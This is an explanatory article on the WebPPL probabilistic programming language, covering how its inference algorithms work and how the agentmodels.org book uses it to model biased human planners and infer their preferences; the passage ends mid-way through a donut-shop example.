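# WebPPL: a probabilistic programming language used to model agents and infer their preferences

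## What is WebPPL, and how does it draw inferences?

WebPPL (pronounced "web people") is a small programming language for reasoning about uncertain situations. Like other probabilistic programming languages, it adds random choices to an ordinary language, along with tools for computing how probable each result is given some evidence. The cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller built WebPPL in 2014 on top of JavaScript, the language of web pages. They explain how it works in their online book *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014), usually shortened to DIPPL. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), by Owain Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, uses WebPPL to model people who plan badly or hold false beliefs, and to infer from their choices what they want.

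WebPPL descends directly from a language named Church. Before Church, researchers mostly described each probabilistic model in a mixture of English and mathematics, then programmed inference for that model by hand. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) separated the two jobs, so that the modeller writes down how the data could have come about and the language supplies the inference. Church extends Lisp. Its `eval` procedure runs an expression and returns one random result, and its `query` procedure does the same given that a stated condition holds.

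WebPPL keeps that division of labour in a simpler language. According to DIPPL, its designers wanted it to be "simple to implement, fairly pleasant to write models in", and wanted other languages, including Church, to be translatable into it. They chose JavaScript because it connects easily to web tools, so readers of either online book can edit a model on the page and run it in the browser.

### Programs as distributions

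A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. Any program that makes random choices and eventually stops defines such a distribution. For example, a program that flips two fair coins and returns the number of heads has four possible runs, each with probability 1/4. Two of them return 1, so the result 1 has probability 1/2. In general, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, and the probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that produce it.

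Conditioning means throwing away the runs that contradict the evidence and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to one. Bayes' rule expresses the same operation as a formula. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D),

where P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and P(H | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards.

WebPPL's deterministic core is a purely functional subset of JavaScript: variable definitions, functions, if-statements, arrays, objects and arithmetic. It has no loops, and WebPPL's *Language Overview* permits assignment only to one special object, the global store. An ordinary variable keeps the value it started with. Repetition comes from recursion, as in this function, which counts the heads before the first tails:

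```
var streak = function(p) {
  return flip(p) ? 1 + streak(p) : 0
}
```

The number of coin flips in a run of `streak` has no upper limit, but for any p below one the program halts with probability one, so it defines a proper distribution. Recursion and functions that accept other functions as arguments are enough to make the JavaScript subset universal, meaning it can express any computation that full JavaScript can.

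A few operators supply the probabilistic part:

- `sample` draws a value from a distribution; `flip(p)` is shorthand for drawing true with probability p.
- `condition` takes a test and discards the runs that fail it.
- `factor(x)` adds x to the log-probability of the current run, before the rescaling.
- `Infer` takes a function with no arguments and returns the distribution of that function's return values.

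Church's `query` returns a sample, whereas `Infer` returns the distribution itself, as an object that the rest of the program can plot, sample from or use to look up the probability of a value. `condition` and `factor` only change a run's weight relative to other runs, so they have no meaning outside an `Infer`, and WebPPL's *Conditioning* page warns that using them elsewhere produces an error. The same page describes `observe`, which conditions on a distribution having produced a given value. Continuous quantities require `observe` because the chance that a random real number exactly equals the measured one is zero, so a plain `condition` would discard every run.

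### Two examples by hand

Suppose someone flips three fair coins and reports that exactly two came up heads. How likely is it that the first coin was one of them? In WebPPL:

```
Infer(function() {
  var first = flip(0.5)
  var second = flip(0.5)
  var third = flip(0.5)
  condition(first + second + third === 2)
  return first
})
```

JavaScript counts true as 1 and false as 0 in a sum. There are eight possible runs, each with probability 1/8, and three satisfy the condition: HHT, HTH and THH. The first coin is heads in two of these three, so the probability that it is heads is 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior probability of heads is 1/2. The probability of exactly two heads is 1/2 if the first coin is heads, because exactly one of the other two must then be heads, and 1/4 if it is tails. The posterior is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

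`factor` does something gentler. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a program that draws n uniformly from 0, 1 and 2, calls `factor(n*n)` and returns n. Adding a number to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e raised to that number, so the three runs, equal at first, now carry weights of e⁰, e¹ and e⁴, or about 1, 2.7 and 54.6. Rescaling gives

P(n = 2) = e⁴ / (1 + e + e⁴) ≈ 0.94,

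with about 0.05 left for n = 1 and 0.02 for n = 0. Nothing has gone to zero. If `factor(first + second + third)` replaces the condition in the coin program, every head multiplies a run's weight by e, and the first coin comes up heads with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73. All eight runs remain possible, including the one with three tails. A `condition` is just the extreme case, a `factor` of zero when the test passes and of minus infinity when it fails. The graded version is what makes it possible to write an agent who usually, though not always, takes the better option.

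### How the compiler makes inference possible

JavaScript normally evaluates `flip(0.5)` once and continues with the value it returns. Exact inference has to run the rest of the program twice, once with heads and once with tails, but an ordinary function can return only once per call.

WebPPL's compiler gets around this by rewriting the whole program in continuation-passing style. In this style, a function never returns. Instead, it takes an extra argument, the continuation, and passes its result to it. The continuation is a function containing the rest of the program. For example, `print(square(3))` becomes `cpsSquare(print, 3)`, which computes 9 and calls `print` on it. For the first flip of the coin program, the continuation amounts to "given a value for `first`, flip the other two coins, test the sum and return `first`". The inference routine receives this continuation and can call it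 any number of times.

DIPPL builds exact enumeration out of this in a few dozen lines. On the coin program the procedure goes as follows.

1. At the first flip, the routine stores two pending runs, one for heads and one for tails. Each consists of the continuation, the value to feed it, and a score, here log 1/2. The routine takes one of them and runs it.
2. That run reaches the second flip and splits again, with scores of log 1/4, and then the third, with scores of log 1/8.
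3. At the condition, the score stays as it is if the sum is two and drops to minus infinity otherwise.
4. When the run ends, the routine turns the score back into a probability and adds it to a running total for the returned value. It then takes up the next pending run.
5. Once no pending runs are left, heads has a total of 2/8 and tails 1/8. The routine divides both by 3/8 and reports 2/3 and 1/3.

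Without loops and assignments, WebPPL code is purely functional, which makes it much easier to convert to this style. It is also safe to resume, because no earlier run can have changed a variable that a stored continuation relies on. However, any ordinary JavaScript functions that a program calls must be deterministic and keep no state between calls, and they cannot take a WebPPL function as an argument. For example, a program can call `Math.log`, but it cannot pass a WebPPL function to a typical JavaScript routine that applies it to each item of a list.

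### What each algorithm costs

Enumeration is exact, and it is the best method for small discrete models. But every additional coin doubles the number of runs, so three coins give eight runs, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. Enumeration can't handle continuous choices at all, because no routine can list every real number. *Approximate Inference Algorithms*, part of ProbMods, an online course on probabilistic models of cognition, gives the example of a program that tries to reproduce a picture out of lines. Enumeration starts in one corner and works methodically through line lengths, so it has to try billions of poor drawings before it reaches a good one.

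The routine can reduce computation by storing the result of an inference and reusing it, or by exploring the most probable partial run first and stopping early. For three coins with heads probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, a most-likely-first search first completes the run tails, heads, tails, which has 73 per cent of the probability. Stopping there gives an approximation, which is poor when the probability is spread thinly over many runs.

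Instead of listing runs, rejection sampling draws them at random and keeps those that satisfy the condition. It needs more runs when the condition is less probable. A five-line example in ProbMods' *Prologue* flips three coins that each land heads with probability 0.1, conditioned on at least two heads. About one run in 36 passes. If the probability of heads were 0.01, about one in 3,400 would pass. The other sampling methods try to avoid discarding so many runs.

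A particle filter runs many copies of the program side by side, 100 by default in WebPPL. Each copy, or particle, pauses when it reaches a piece of evidence. The filter then resamples the particles, so those that predicted the evidence well tend to be duplicated and the others tend to be dropped. Copying a particle takes little computation because a paused particle is little more than a continuation, a function that resumes the program when called. The work grows with the number of particles and the length of the program, not with the number of possible runs. This suits problems where evidence arrives bit by bit, such as tracking a moving object from noisy radar readings.

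Particle filtering suits other problems much less. If all the evidence comes at the end of the program, the filter can't use it to select particles along the way, so the modeller may have to reorder the program to put each observation directly after the choices it bears on. If only a few particles fit a new observation, resampling fills the whole population with copies of those few, and the estimate becomes unreliable. A plain particle filter also can't revise the early choices of the particles it keeps.

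Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, can revise them. It starts from one complete run and wanders through the space of runs by making changes. As DIPPL implements it, the routine records the continuation at every random choice, picks one of those choices, draws a new value there and reruns the program from that point. It then accepts or rejects the new run by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Writing p for a run's unnormalised probability and q(x→x′) for the chance of proposing x′ from x, the acceptance probability for moving from x to x′ is

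min(1, p(x′) q(x′→x) / (p(x) q(x→x′))).

The normalising constant cancels because p appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the routine doesn't have to sum over all runs. Over many steps, the walk visits each run in proportion to its probability. The compiler rewrites the program a second time to give each random choice an address, so that the routine can look up old values and reuse them instead of redrawing everything after the changed choice.

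The walk's samples match the right distribution only in the long term. Early samples reflect the starting point, so users discard a burn-in period. Neighbouring samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them may hold far less information than a thousand independent draws. The walk can also get stuck. ProbMods has an example with ten random numbers between 0 and 1 whose sum must lie very close to 5. Changing one number at a time nearly always spoils the sum, so the walk accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of its proposals. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a variant that uses gradients to move all the numbers together, does far better here, but it works only on continuous choices and is sensitive to its step size. A hard `condition` can also make it difficult to start the walk, which must begin from a run that satisfies the condition.

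According to WebPPL's *Inference*, if the user doesn't name a method, `Infer` chooses among enumeration, rejection sampling, particle filtering and MCMC based on the model's structure. Enumeration is feasible for most of the small agent models that Evans and colleagues built, and it gives exact probabilities. This is useful for working out what a choice reveals about a person, because any odd result must come from the model.

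### Inference inside inference

`Infer` is an ordinary function, so the function passed to one `Infer` can itself call `Infer`. ProbMods presents this nesting as a general way to represent reasoning about reasoning. The inner inference represents what one person concludes or decides, and the outer one represents another person's reasoning about them.

A short example is a coordination game of the kind the economist Thomas Schelling studied. Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* credits the probabilistic-program version to Stuhlmüller and Goodman. In Evans and colleagues' version, Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two bars but have lost their phones. Out of habit, each would go to the more popular bar with probability 0.55. Alice's program samples a bar for her from this habit, samples a bar for Bob from the distribution that `Infer` returns for his program, and conditions on the two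 bars being the same. This condition represents Alice's goal rather than evidence, since she has seen nothing of Bob, and the resulting distribution describes her choice.

If Bob follows only habit, Alice goes to the popular bar with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), about 0.60. But Bob wants to meet Alice too, so his program should contain an inference about hers, which contains one about his, and so on. A depth counter stops the regress by making the innermost Bob follow habit. Each inference multiplies the odds in favour of the popular bar by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9. With the counter at 2, Alice's probability is 0.69; at 5 it is 0.88. At 10, the value in the published program, the odds are (11/9)²⁰, roughly 55 to 1, and the probability is 0.98. A slight shared habit makes the popular bar almost certain, although neither friend cares which bar they end up in. This result depends heavily on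 the cutoff, and nothing in the model justifies choosing ten levels over two. How many levels real people use is an empirical question.

Nesting also multiplies the computation. At depth 10, the program involves twenty distinct inferences, one for each friend at each level. Without caching, each inference would run the one below it twice, once for each bar its reasoner might pick, for a total of more than a million. Evans and colleagues therefore cache the results of both functions, which reduces the total to twenty. This works because the inner answers are exact and never change. When a model is too large to enumerate, every step of the outer inference may require a new approximate inner inference, whose errors affect the outer result.

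Algebra can sometimes remove the inner layers, as in the odds calculation above, which replaces twenty inferences with a power of 11/9. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) similarly uses equations to eliminate the inner inferences from another Alice-and-Bob program. No such shortcut exists for nested models in general. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes nested conditioning as computationally challenging in general, and gives a fixed limit on recursion depth as the basic approach.

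## How is an agent with biases written as a program?

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (agentmodels.org) builds its agents in stages, from a diner choosing a restaurant to people who abandon their own plans. Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote it with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, where Evans worked, announced it as a guide to creating richer models of human planning, including biases. A companion library on GitHub, *webppl-agents*, provides ready-made agents, small environments for them and a function for drawing the results. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* (2026), WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, so the site keeps a frozen 2019 build to ensure its examples still work.

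### Choosing as inference

*Agents as probabilistic programs*, the book's first chapter on decisions, starts with Tom, who wants pizza and can go to an Italian or a French restaurant. An ordinary program would calculate the utility of each option, a number for how much Tom values it, and return the option with the larger number. The book also gives a version that picks a restaurant at random, works out what Tom would eat there, and conditions on the meal being pizza. Conditioning keeps only the runs in which Tom picked the Italian restaurant, so he goes there. Researchers call this planning as inference. The bar game used the same method to make Alice look for Bob, with the condition representing a goal.

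Meals are less predictable in the next example. Each restaurant has bad, good and spectacular nights, which Tom values at −10, 6 and 8.

| Restaurant | Bad | Good | Spectacular | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Conditioning on the best outcome no longer works. A spectacular meal is four times as likely at the Italian, so Tom would go there 80 per cent of the time and ignore the one-in-five risk of a terrible evening. He should care about the average, so the program weights each action by its expected utility instead:

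```
Infer(function() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french'])
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action))
  return action
})
```

Because `factor` works on log-probabilities, the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(a)), where EU is expected utility. This is called the softmax rule. With α = 1, Tom picks the French restaurant with probability e^5.3 / (e^5.3 + e^3.2), or about 89 per cent. With α = 2, the probability rises to 98.5 per cent. At α = 0, he is equally likely to pick either restaurant, and as α increases without limit, the probability that he picks the better one approaches 1.

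The function `expectedUtility` contains its own `Infer`, which averages over the possible meals before passing the result to `factor`. This inner inference is necessary because if the program simulated a single meal and passed its utility straight to `factor`, the exponential would give far too much weight to evenings when the meal happened to be good, and Tom would choose the Italian 62 per cent of the time.

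### Sequences of choices

Most decisions depend on later ones. The standard model for such decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, the actions A(s) available in each state, a transition function T(s, a) that gives the distribution of the next state, and a utility function U(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

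An action's expected utility now includes everything that follows from it:

EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E[EU_s′[a′]],

where E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from T(s, a), and the next action a′, drawn from the agent's own softmax rule in s′. To evaluate an action, the agent therefore has to predict what it will do next.

*Sequential decision problems* turns this equation into two functions that call each other. In its example, an agent on a line of whole numbers can step left, stay put or step right, and gets a utility of 1 for each time step it spends at 3.

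```
var act = function(state, timeLeft) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = uniformDraw([-1, 0, 1])
    factor(100 * expectedUtility(state, action, timeLeft))
    return action
  })
}

var expectedUtility = function(state, action, timeLeft) {
  var u = utility(state, action)
  return timeLeft === 1 ? u :
    u + expectation(Infer(function() {
      var nextState = transition(state, action)
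      var nextAction = sample(act(nextState, timeLeft - 1))
      return expectedUtility(nextState, nextAction, timeLeft - 1)
    }))
}
```

Suppose the agent starts at 0 with four time steps. It can reach 3 in time only if it moves right three times in a row. When α is 100, the agent expects to do this, so the first step right is worth almost exactly 1 and the agent takes it. When α is 1, the agent expects to be unreliable, stepping right from 1 with probability 0.47 and from 2 with probability 0.58. The first step is therefore worth only 0.27, and the agent takes it just 40 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

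The program is very slow as written. The agent can move left, stay or move right at each step, so the number of paths to explore is 3 after one step, 9 after two and 59,049 after ten. Most of this work is repeated, because many paths lead to the same place: after ten steps the agent can be in only 21 places. Three paths lead back to 0 after two steps (stay twice, left then right, right then left), and the program plans afresh at the end of each. As in the bar game, caching avoids this repetition, here by wrapping both functions in `dp.cache`. The running time then grows polynomially with the number of states and time steps instead of exponentially.

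The agent uses `expectedUtility` to simulate the future, and a separate function, `simulate`, plays out what actually happens. For the agents so far, the two agree. The biased agents later in the book wrongly predict either the world or their own future actions.

Randomness can be in the world or in the agent's choices. In *MDPs and Gridworld in WebPPL*, Alice is hiking towards a peak that gives her a utility of 10. She can take a short path along the top of a steep hill or a longer, safer one. Falling lowers her utility by 10. If the ground is slippery, so that one move in ten goes sideways, she plans for the risk and takes the longer path. Softmax noise makes her choices random instead, but it hardly changes her route, because she often makes small mistakes, such as dawdling, and rarely makes large ones, such as walking off a cliff. An agent with α = 1 picks the worse of two options 48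 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, but only about twice in a billion choices if they differ by 20.

### Agents who don't know everything

Alice can see the whole map, unlike an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a POMDP as an MDP in which the agent gets partial or noisy observations of the state before it has to act. The agent therefore needs a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation.

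In WebPPL, the belief update is another short inference. The program samples a state from the old belief, simulates what the agent would observe in that state, and conditions on the simulated observation matching the actual one.

The book's main test is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. Suppose an arm pays out either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the higher rate. That probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, if the arm pays out, and falls to 0.5 if it doesn't.

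An optimal POMDP agent also simulates its future belief updates. It can predict that pulling an unfamiliar arm now will help it choose later, so it will give up some immediate reward for information. Giving the agent a false belief requires changing only the prior in the code. An agent who is sure that a closed restaurant is open will walk to it, and every step of its planning is correct given what it believes.

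### Why random error is not enough

These agents already allow for any utility function, any starting belief and any amount of noise, which can explain a lot of odd behaviour. *Cognitive biases and bounded rationality* argues that this flexibility can't explain the behaviour of Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried several times to quit and still wants to, is fully informed about the health effects, and knows from experience what the cravings are like.

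False beliefs are a poor explanation, since Fred seems to have none that matter. In a POMDP, only an observation can change a belief, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him new information about the world. So a craving wouldn't lead him to believe briefly that smoking is good for him and then change his mind after the cigarette.

Adding noise to Fred's choices doesn't explain his behaviour either. A softmax agent never gives a worse option more probability than a better one, so with two options it picks the worse one at most half the time, whatever the value of α. Under a model that allows only this kind of error, Fred's daily smoking implies that he prefers to smoke. That conclusion, which some economists would accept, doesn't explain why he would buy nicotine patches or throw his cigarettes away. Setting α close to zero doesn't help, because Fred would then smoke on only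 about half of all days and make his other decisions almost at random too. Real people can fail predictably in one part of life and be competent in the rest.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model can predict the behaviour of a person with biases well and still be wrong about what the person values. "Fred likes smoking" and "Fred keeps giving in to temptation" can both predict that Fred will smoke tomorrow, but they imply very different ways of helping him.

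### Discounting and changes of mind

The book models time inconsistency, the habit of making plans and later abandoning them, in more detail than any other bias. It explains this habit by hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the constant k sets how impatient the agent is.

For example, suppose an agent with k = 1 and utility equal to the number of dollars must choose between $100 and $110 a day later. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. The two are worth the same when the $100 is nine days away. Once it is closer than that, the agent prefers the $100 and drops its plan, although it has learned nothing new.

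Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each day of delay, never causes such a reversal. At a factor of 0.95 a day, the $110 is worth 4.5 per cent more than the $100, whether the $100 is due now or in a month. *Time inconsistency I* cites a proof by the economist Robert Strotz that, in continuous time, only exponential discounting has this property. Hyperbolic discounting can cause reversals because its curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. In Evans and colleagues' conference slides, one extra day of delay cuts the value of an immediate reward by two-thirds, but cuts the value of a reward four days away by less than a fifth.

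The discount function alone doesn't settle how an agent plans, because planning also requires a prediction of later choices. Evans and colleagues add the delay d to the earlier equations:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU_{s,d}[a])

EU_{s,d}[a] = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{s′,d+1}[a′]]

C(a; s, d) is the probability that the agent chooses a in state s when it considers that choice from d steps away. When the agent really acts, d is zero. The only remaining question is where the predicted next action a′ comes from:

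- The Naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d+1). It assumes that its future self will weigh rewards as it does today.
- The Sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0). It knows that when the moment comes, that choice will be immediate too.

In the program, the two differ only in whether one function call contains `delay + 1` or `0`. Today's agent applies the same discount to the outcome in both cases.

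The money example shows what that one term does. Thirty days ahead, the Naive agent simulates its future choice at a delay of 30, compares 3.23 with 3.44, and predicts that it will wait for the $110. The Sophisticated agent simulates the same choice at a delay of zero, compares 100 with 55, and correctly predicts that it will take the $100. If neither can commit in advance, both end up with the $100. If they can pay today to lock in the $110, the Sophisticated agent will pay up to 3.44 − 3.23, or about 21 cents, while the Naive agent will pay nothing because it already expects to wait. The lock is good by the agent's preferences today but bad by its preferences on day 30, when it would rather have the money at once.

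This vocabulary comes from economics. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the definitions of Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who used a simpler curve. In β–δ discounting, an immediate reward keeps its full value and a reward at delay t is multiplied by βδᵗ. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the $110 is again worth 55 against 100 on the day the $100 is available. On any earlier day the comparison is 55 against 50, so the agent switches to the $100 only on the day it is available, instead of nine days before. Researchers still use this form partly because the mathematics is easier to work with. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2025) extends an explicit formula for such agents' behaviour beyond the case δ = 1. The book uses the hyperbola because it is simple and well studied, but readers can use another curve by replacing that one expression in the program.

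### Agents who don't look far ahead

People also plan badly because good planning is hard. The number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows rapidly with the size of a POMDP, so any agent with limited time will fail on some problems. The book calls such limits cognitive bounds. It uses "bias" only for mistakes that a simple computer could avoid, such as time inconsistency, but doesn't claim a sharp distinction between the two. *Bounded Agents* models two planning shortcuts.

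A Reward-myopic agent ignores any reward more than C_g steps ahead when it plans. With a horizon of a thousand steps and C_g = 5, it chooses its first action by considering only the first five steps, then moves on one step and plans again. Like the Naive discounter, it makes plans that its later selves may not follow, but it needs much less computation. It does badly when the reward comes only after a long effort, such as climbing a mountain that gets more exhausting all the way to the top.

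In bandit problems, even an agent that looks only one step ahead (C_g = 1) can do well. The book tests such an agent on two arms. The first gives a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.25, and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The agent's prior favours the first arm, with an expected reward of 0.75 against 0.5 for the second. The first arm's true average is only 0.375, so low rewards lead the agent towards the second. Over 100 pulls, the agent's average reward comes close to 0.5, the best possible average for someone who knew the arms' reward probabilities in advance.

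That agent needs its softmax noise, which occasionally makes it try an option that looks worse. In a simplified version of the book's example, a skier plans ten annual holidays. Tahoe is worth 1 for certain. Chile is worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so a single trip there has an expected value of 0.5. Trying Chile first loses 0.5 on average on that trip, but it gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 4 on each of the nine later trips, which adds 3.6 on average. A noiseless agent with C_g = 1 compares 0.5 with 1 and goes to Tahoe all ten times.

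An Update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will learn nothing from observations more than C_m steps ahead. In the program, its simulated future self skips the belief update once the delay reaches C_m. The real agent keeps learning, so this is also a mistaken model of its own future. With C_m = 1, the skier values a first trip to Chile correctly, because one visit reveals what Chile is worth and the agent counts the benefit over all nine later trips.

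Bandits suit this shortcut because the agent can pull any arm at any time, so it never has to travel to learn something. In the book's test on five-pull bandits, the Update-myopic agent scored about as well as the optimal one, and its running time grew more slowly with the number of pulls. The chapter also cites evidence that this kind of planning fits how people play simple bandits, which makes it a plausible model of human behaviour.

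The Update-myopic agent fails when information is some distance away. Suppose an agent is looking for dinner in a strange city without a phone, and can judge a restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. The agent knows that restaurant A has a utility of 3. It also knows that restaurants D and E are further away and that one has a utility of 5 and the other 0, but it doesn't know which is which. Each step lowers utility by only 0.01. The optimal agent walks over, looks inside, and eats at the good one for a utility of almost 5. If C_m is too small to cover the walk, the Update-myopic agent assumes that it still won't be able to tell D and E apart when it arrives. It values the trip at 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, so it settles for A or checks somewhere closer.

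## How are preferences inferred from an agent's choices?

The diner might walk into restaurant A because they like A best, because they think D and E are both bad, or because they plan too few steps ahead to consider them. To learn what the diner wants, an observer has to infer what kinds of agent could have made that choice. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Evans and colleagues note in their slides that people act on preferences they can't report as numbers, such as those behind a detailed holiday plan.

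*Inference about inference*, a chapter from the first edition of ProbMods, gives a small example in which Sally faces a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel 90 per cent of the time and a cookie otherwise, and button b gives each half the time. Sally presses b. She probably wants a cookie, even though b favours neither food, because if she had wanted a bagel she would probably have pressed a. Suppose Sally plans by conditioning on getting the food she wants, as Tom did with his pizza. She then presses b with probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 if she wants a cookie and 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 if she wants a bagel. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants a cookie is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 0.70.

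### The posterior over agents

Replacing Sally's two goals with a whole range of possible agents gives the general method. In *Joint inference of biases and preferences I*, a later chapter of the agentmodels.org book, an agent is a list of settings

θ = (U, b₀, α, k, ν, C),

where U is the utility function, b₀ the initial beliefs, α the softmax parameter and k the discount rate. The setting ν makes the agent Naive or Sophisticated, and C is the planning bound of a myopic agent. The observer sees a sequence of states s, observations o and actions a, and computes

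P(θ | s, o, a) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C).

P(θ) is the prior probability of that agent. Each factor in the product is the softmax probability that such an agent would take the action observed at step i. The observer computes bᵢ, the belief the agent would hold at that step, by starting from b₀ and updating on everything the agent has seen so far. The ∝ sign means that the results still need to be normalized.

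The result is a single distribution over preferences, beliefs and biases together, which is why the book calls the method joint inference. Summing over the other settings gives the probability of any one setting, such as a high discount rate.

Utilities and discount rates can be any real number, which enumeration can't handle. Evans and colleagues therefore allow each parameter only a short list of values and enumerate every combination. The answer is exact for agents with the listed values, but doesn't cover agents whose values fall between them.

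### The procrastinator

The chapter's main example is a person with ten days to do a task. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1. The reward comes the day after the work, so the ninth day is the last chance to earn it. The reward also shrinks by 0.1 for every day the person waits. The person waits eight days and does the work on the ninth.

A Naive agent with a reward of 4 and k = 2 behaves this way. On the first day, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, because the delay reduces the penalty for working by more than it reduces the value of the reward. The agent waits, expecting to work the next day, but then the same comparison leads it to wait again. On the ninth day, it can no longer postpone the work. Working is now worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and not working is worth 0, so the agent works.

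The observer doesn't know the reward, the discount rate or the noise. Without its plotting code, and with some parts shortened, the observer's program is:

```
Infer(function() {
  var reward = uniformDraw([0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8])
  var k = uniformDraw([0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4])
  var alpha = sample(alphaPrior)
  var act = makeAgent(reward, k, alpha).act
  map(function(day) {
    observe(act(day.state, 0), day.action)
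  }, observedDays)
  return {reward: reward, k: k, alpha: alpha}
})
```

The first three lines of the function define the prior, which covers 200 agents. `alphaPrior` allows α to be 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The lowest value, which makes the agent noisiest, has a probability of 0.1, the highest has 0.3 and the others have 0.2 each. `makeAgent` builds the Naive agent with settings from the prior, and each `observe` multiplies the run's weight by the probability of that day's action. The 0 in the code is the delay.

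The chapter compares this observer with one that fixes k at 0 and so assumes that the agent plans optimally, apart from softmax noise. With two days left and the work not done, the observer that assumes optimality gives a probability of 0.005 that the agent will do it at the last minute, while the observer that allows discounting gives about 0.2.

Both numbers are easy to understand if noise is left out at first. Each combination of reward and k then produces one of three patterns:

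| k | Works on day one | Waits, then works on day nine | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 to 8 | none | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
| 4 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The observer that assumes optimality considers only the top row. After eight days of waiting, the only remaining reward is 0.5, which is less than the cost of the work, so this observer is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough to do it. The small remaining probability comes from very noisy agents. The observer that allows discounting still has 16 combinations. The agent works on day nine in 4 of them, which would make the probability of work that day 0.25, but noise lowers it to about 0.2. Most of the remaining probability is on agents who will never do the work, either because the reward is tiny or because they discount it too steeply.

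When the person then does the work, the observer that allows discounting rules out the agents who never work and is left mainly with rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8. Its estimate of the reward goes up a lot, but its estimate of the noise hardly changes.

The observer that assumes optimality has to revise almost all its estimates. It now infers that the reward is much larger than the cost and that the person is extremely noisy, since only noise could explain passing up a good option day after day. With a reward of 4, an agent without discounting would wait eight times in a row about once in 160,000 tries if α = 10, and about once in 600 if α = 1.

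Both observers conclude that the person values the task, but they would predict different behaviour on the next one. An agent with α = 1 and no discounting is slightly more likely than not to start on the first day, whereas a Naive discounter will leave it to the last minute again.

### The option nobody tried

The chapter's other example is a bandit problem with two arms. One arm always gives chocolate, and the other either always gives champagne or always gives nothing. The agent starts out 70 per cent sure that the second arm gives nothing. The observer knows this belief and that champagne is worth 20 to the agent, but doesn't know what chocolate is worth. On the first trial, the agent takes the chocolate.

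How much this reveals depends on how many trials there are. Suppose chocolate is worth c, which is less than 20, and there are N trials. Always taking chocolate gives cN. Trying the other arm first gives 0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × c(N − 1) on average, because the agent can go back to chocolate if it finds nothing. An optimal agent therefore starts with chocolate only if

c > 6N / (0.3N + 0.7).

Chocolate has to be worth more than 9.2 with two trials and more than 15.9 with nine, since there is more time to enjoy any champagne. A Reward-myopic agent that looks one step ahead compares chocolate's value, c, with 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many trials remain.

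In the chapter's prior, the utility of chocolate is a whole number from 0 to 19, or 25, with an average of about 10. An observer that assumes the agent is optimal raises this estimate to 15.5 after seeing the agent's choice in a two-trial problem, and to 19 in a nine-trial problem. An observer that gives a prior probability of 0.4 to one-step planning, and spreads the rest over longer horizons, estimates about 14.6 and 15.0 in the same two problems. It attributes most of the agent's lack of exploration to short-sighted planning rather than a strong preference for chocolate.

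Neither observer can tell from one choice which explanation is right. An observer who also didn't know the agent's beliefs would have to consider another explanation, that the agent thought it had almost no chance of getting champagne.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

The 2016 paper by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman applies joint inference to routes on a small street map. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice starts along the shortest route to the cafe, but it takes her past D2, where she stops to eat donuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the cafe.

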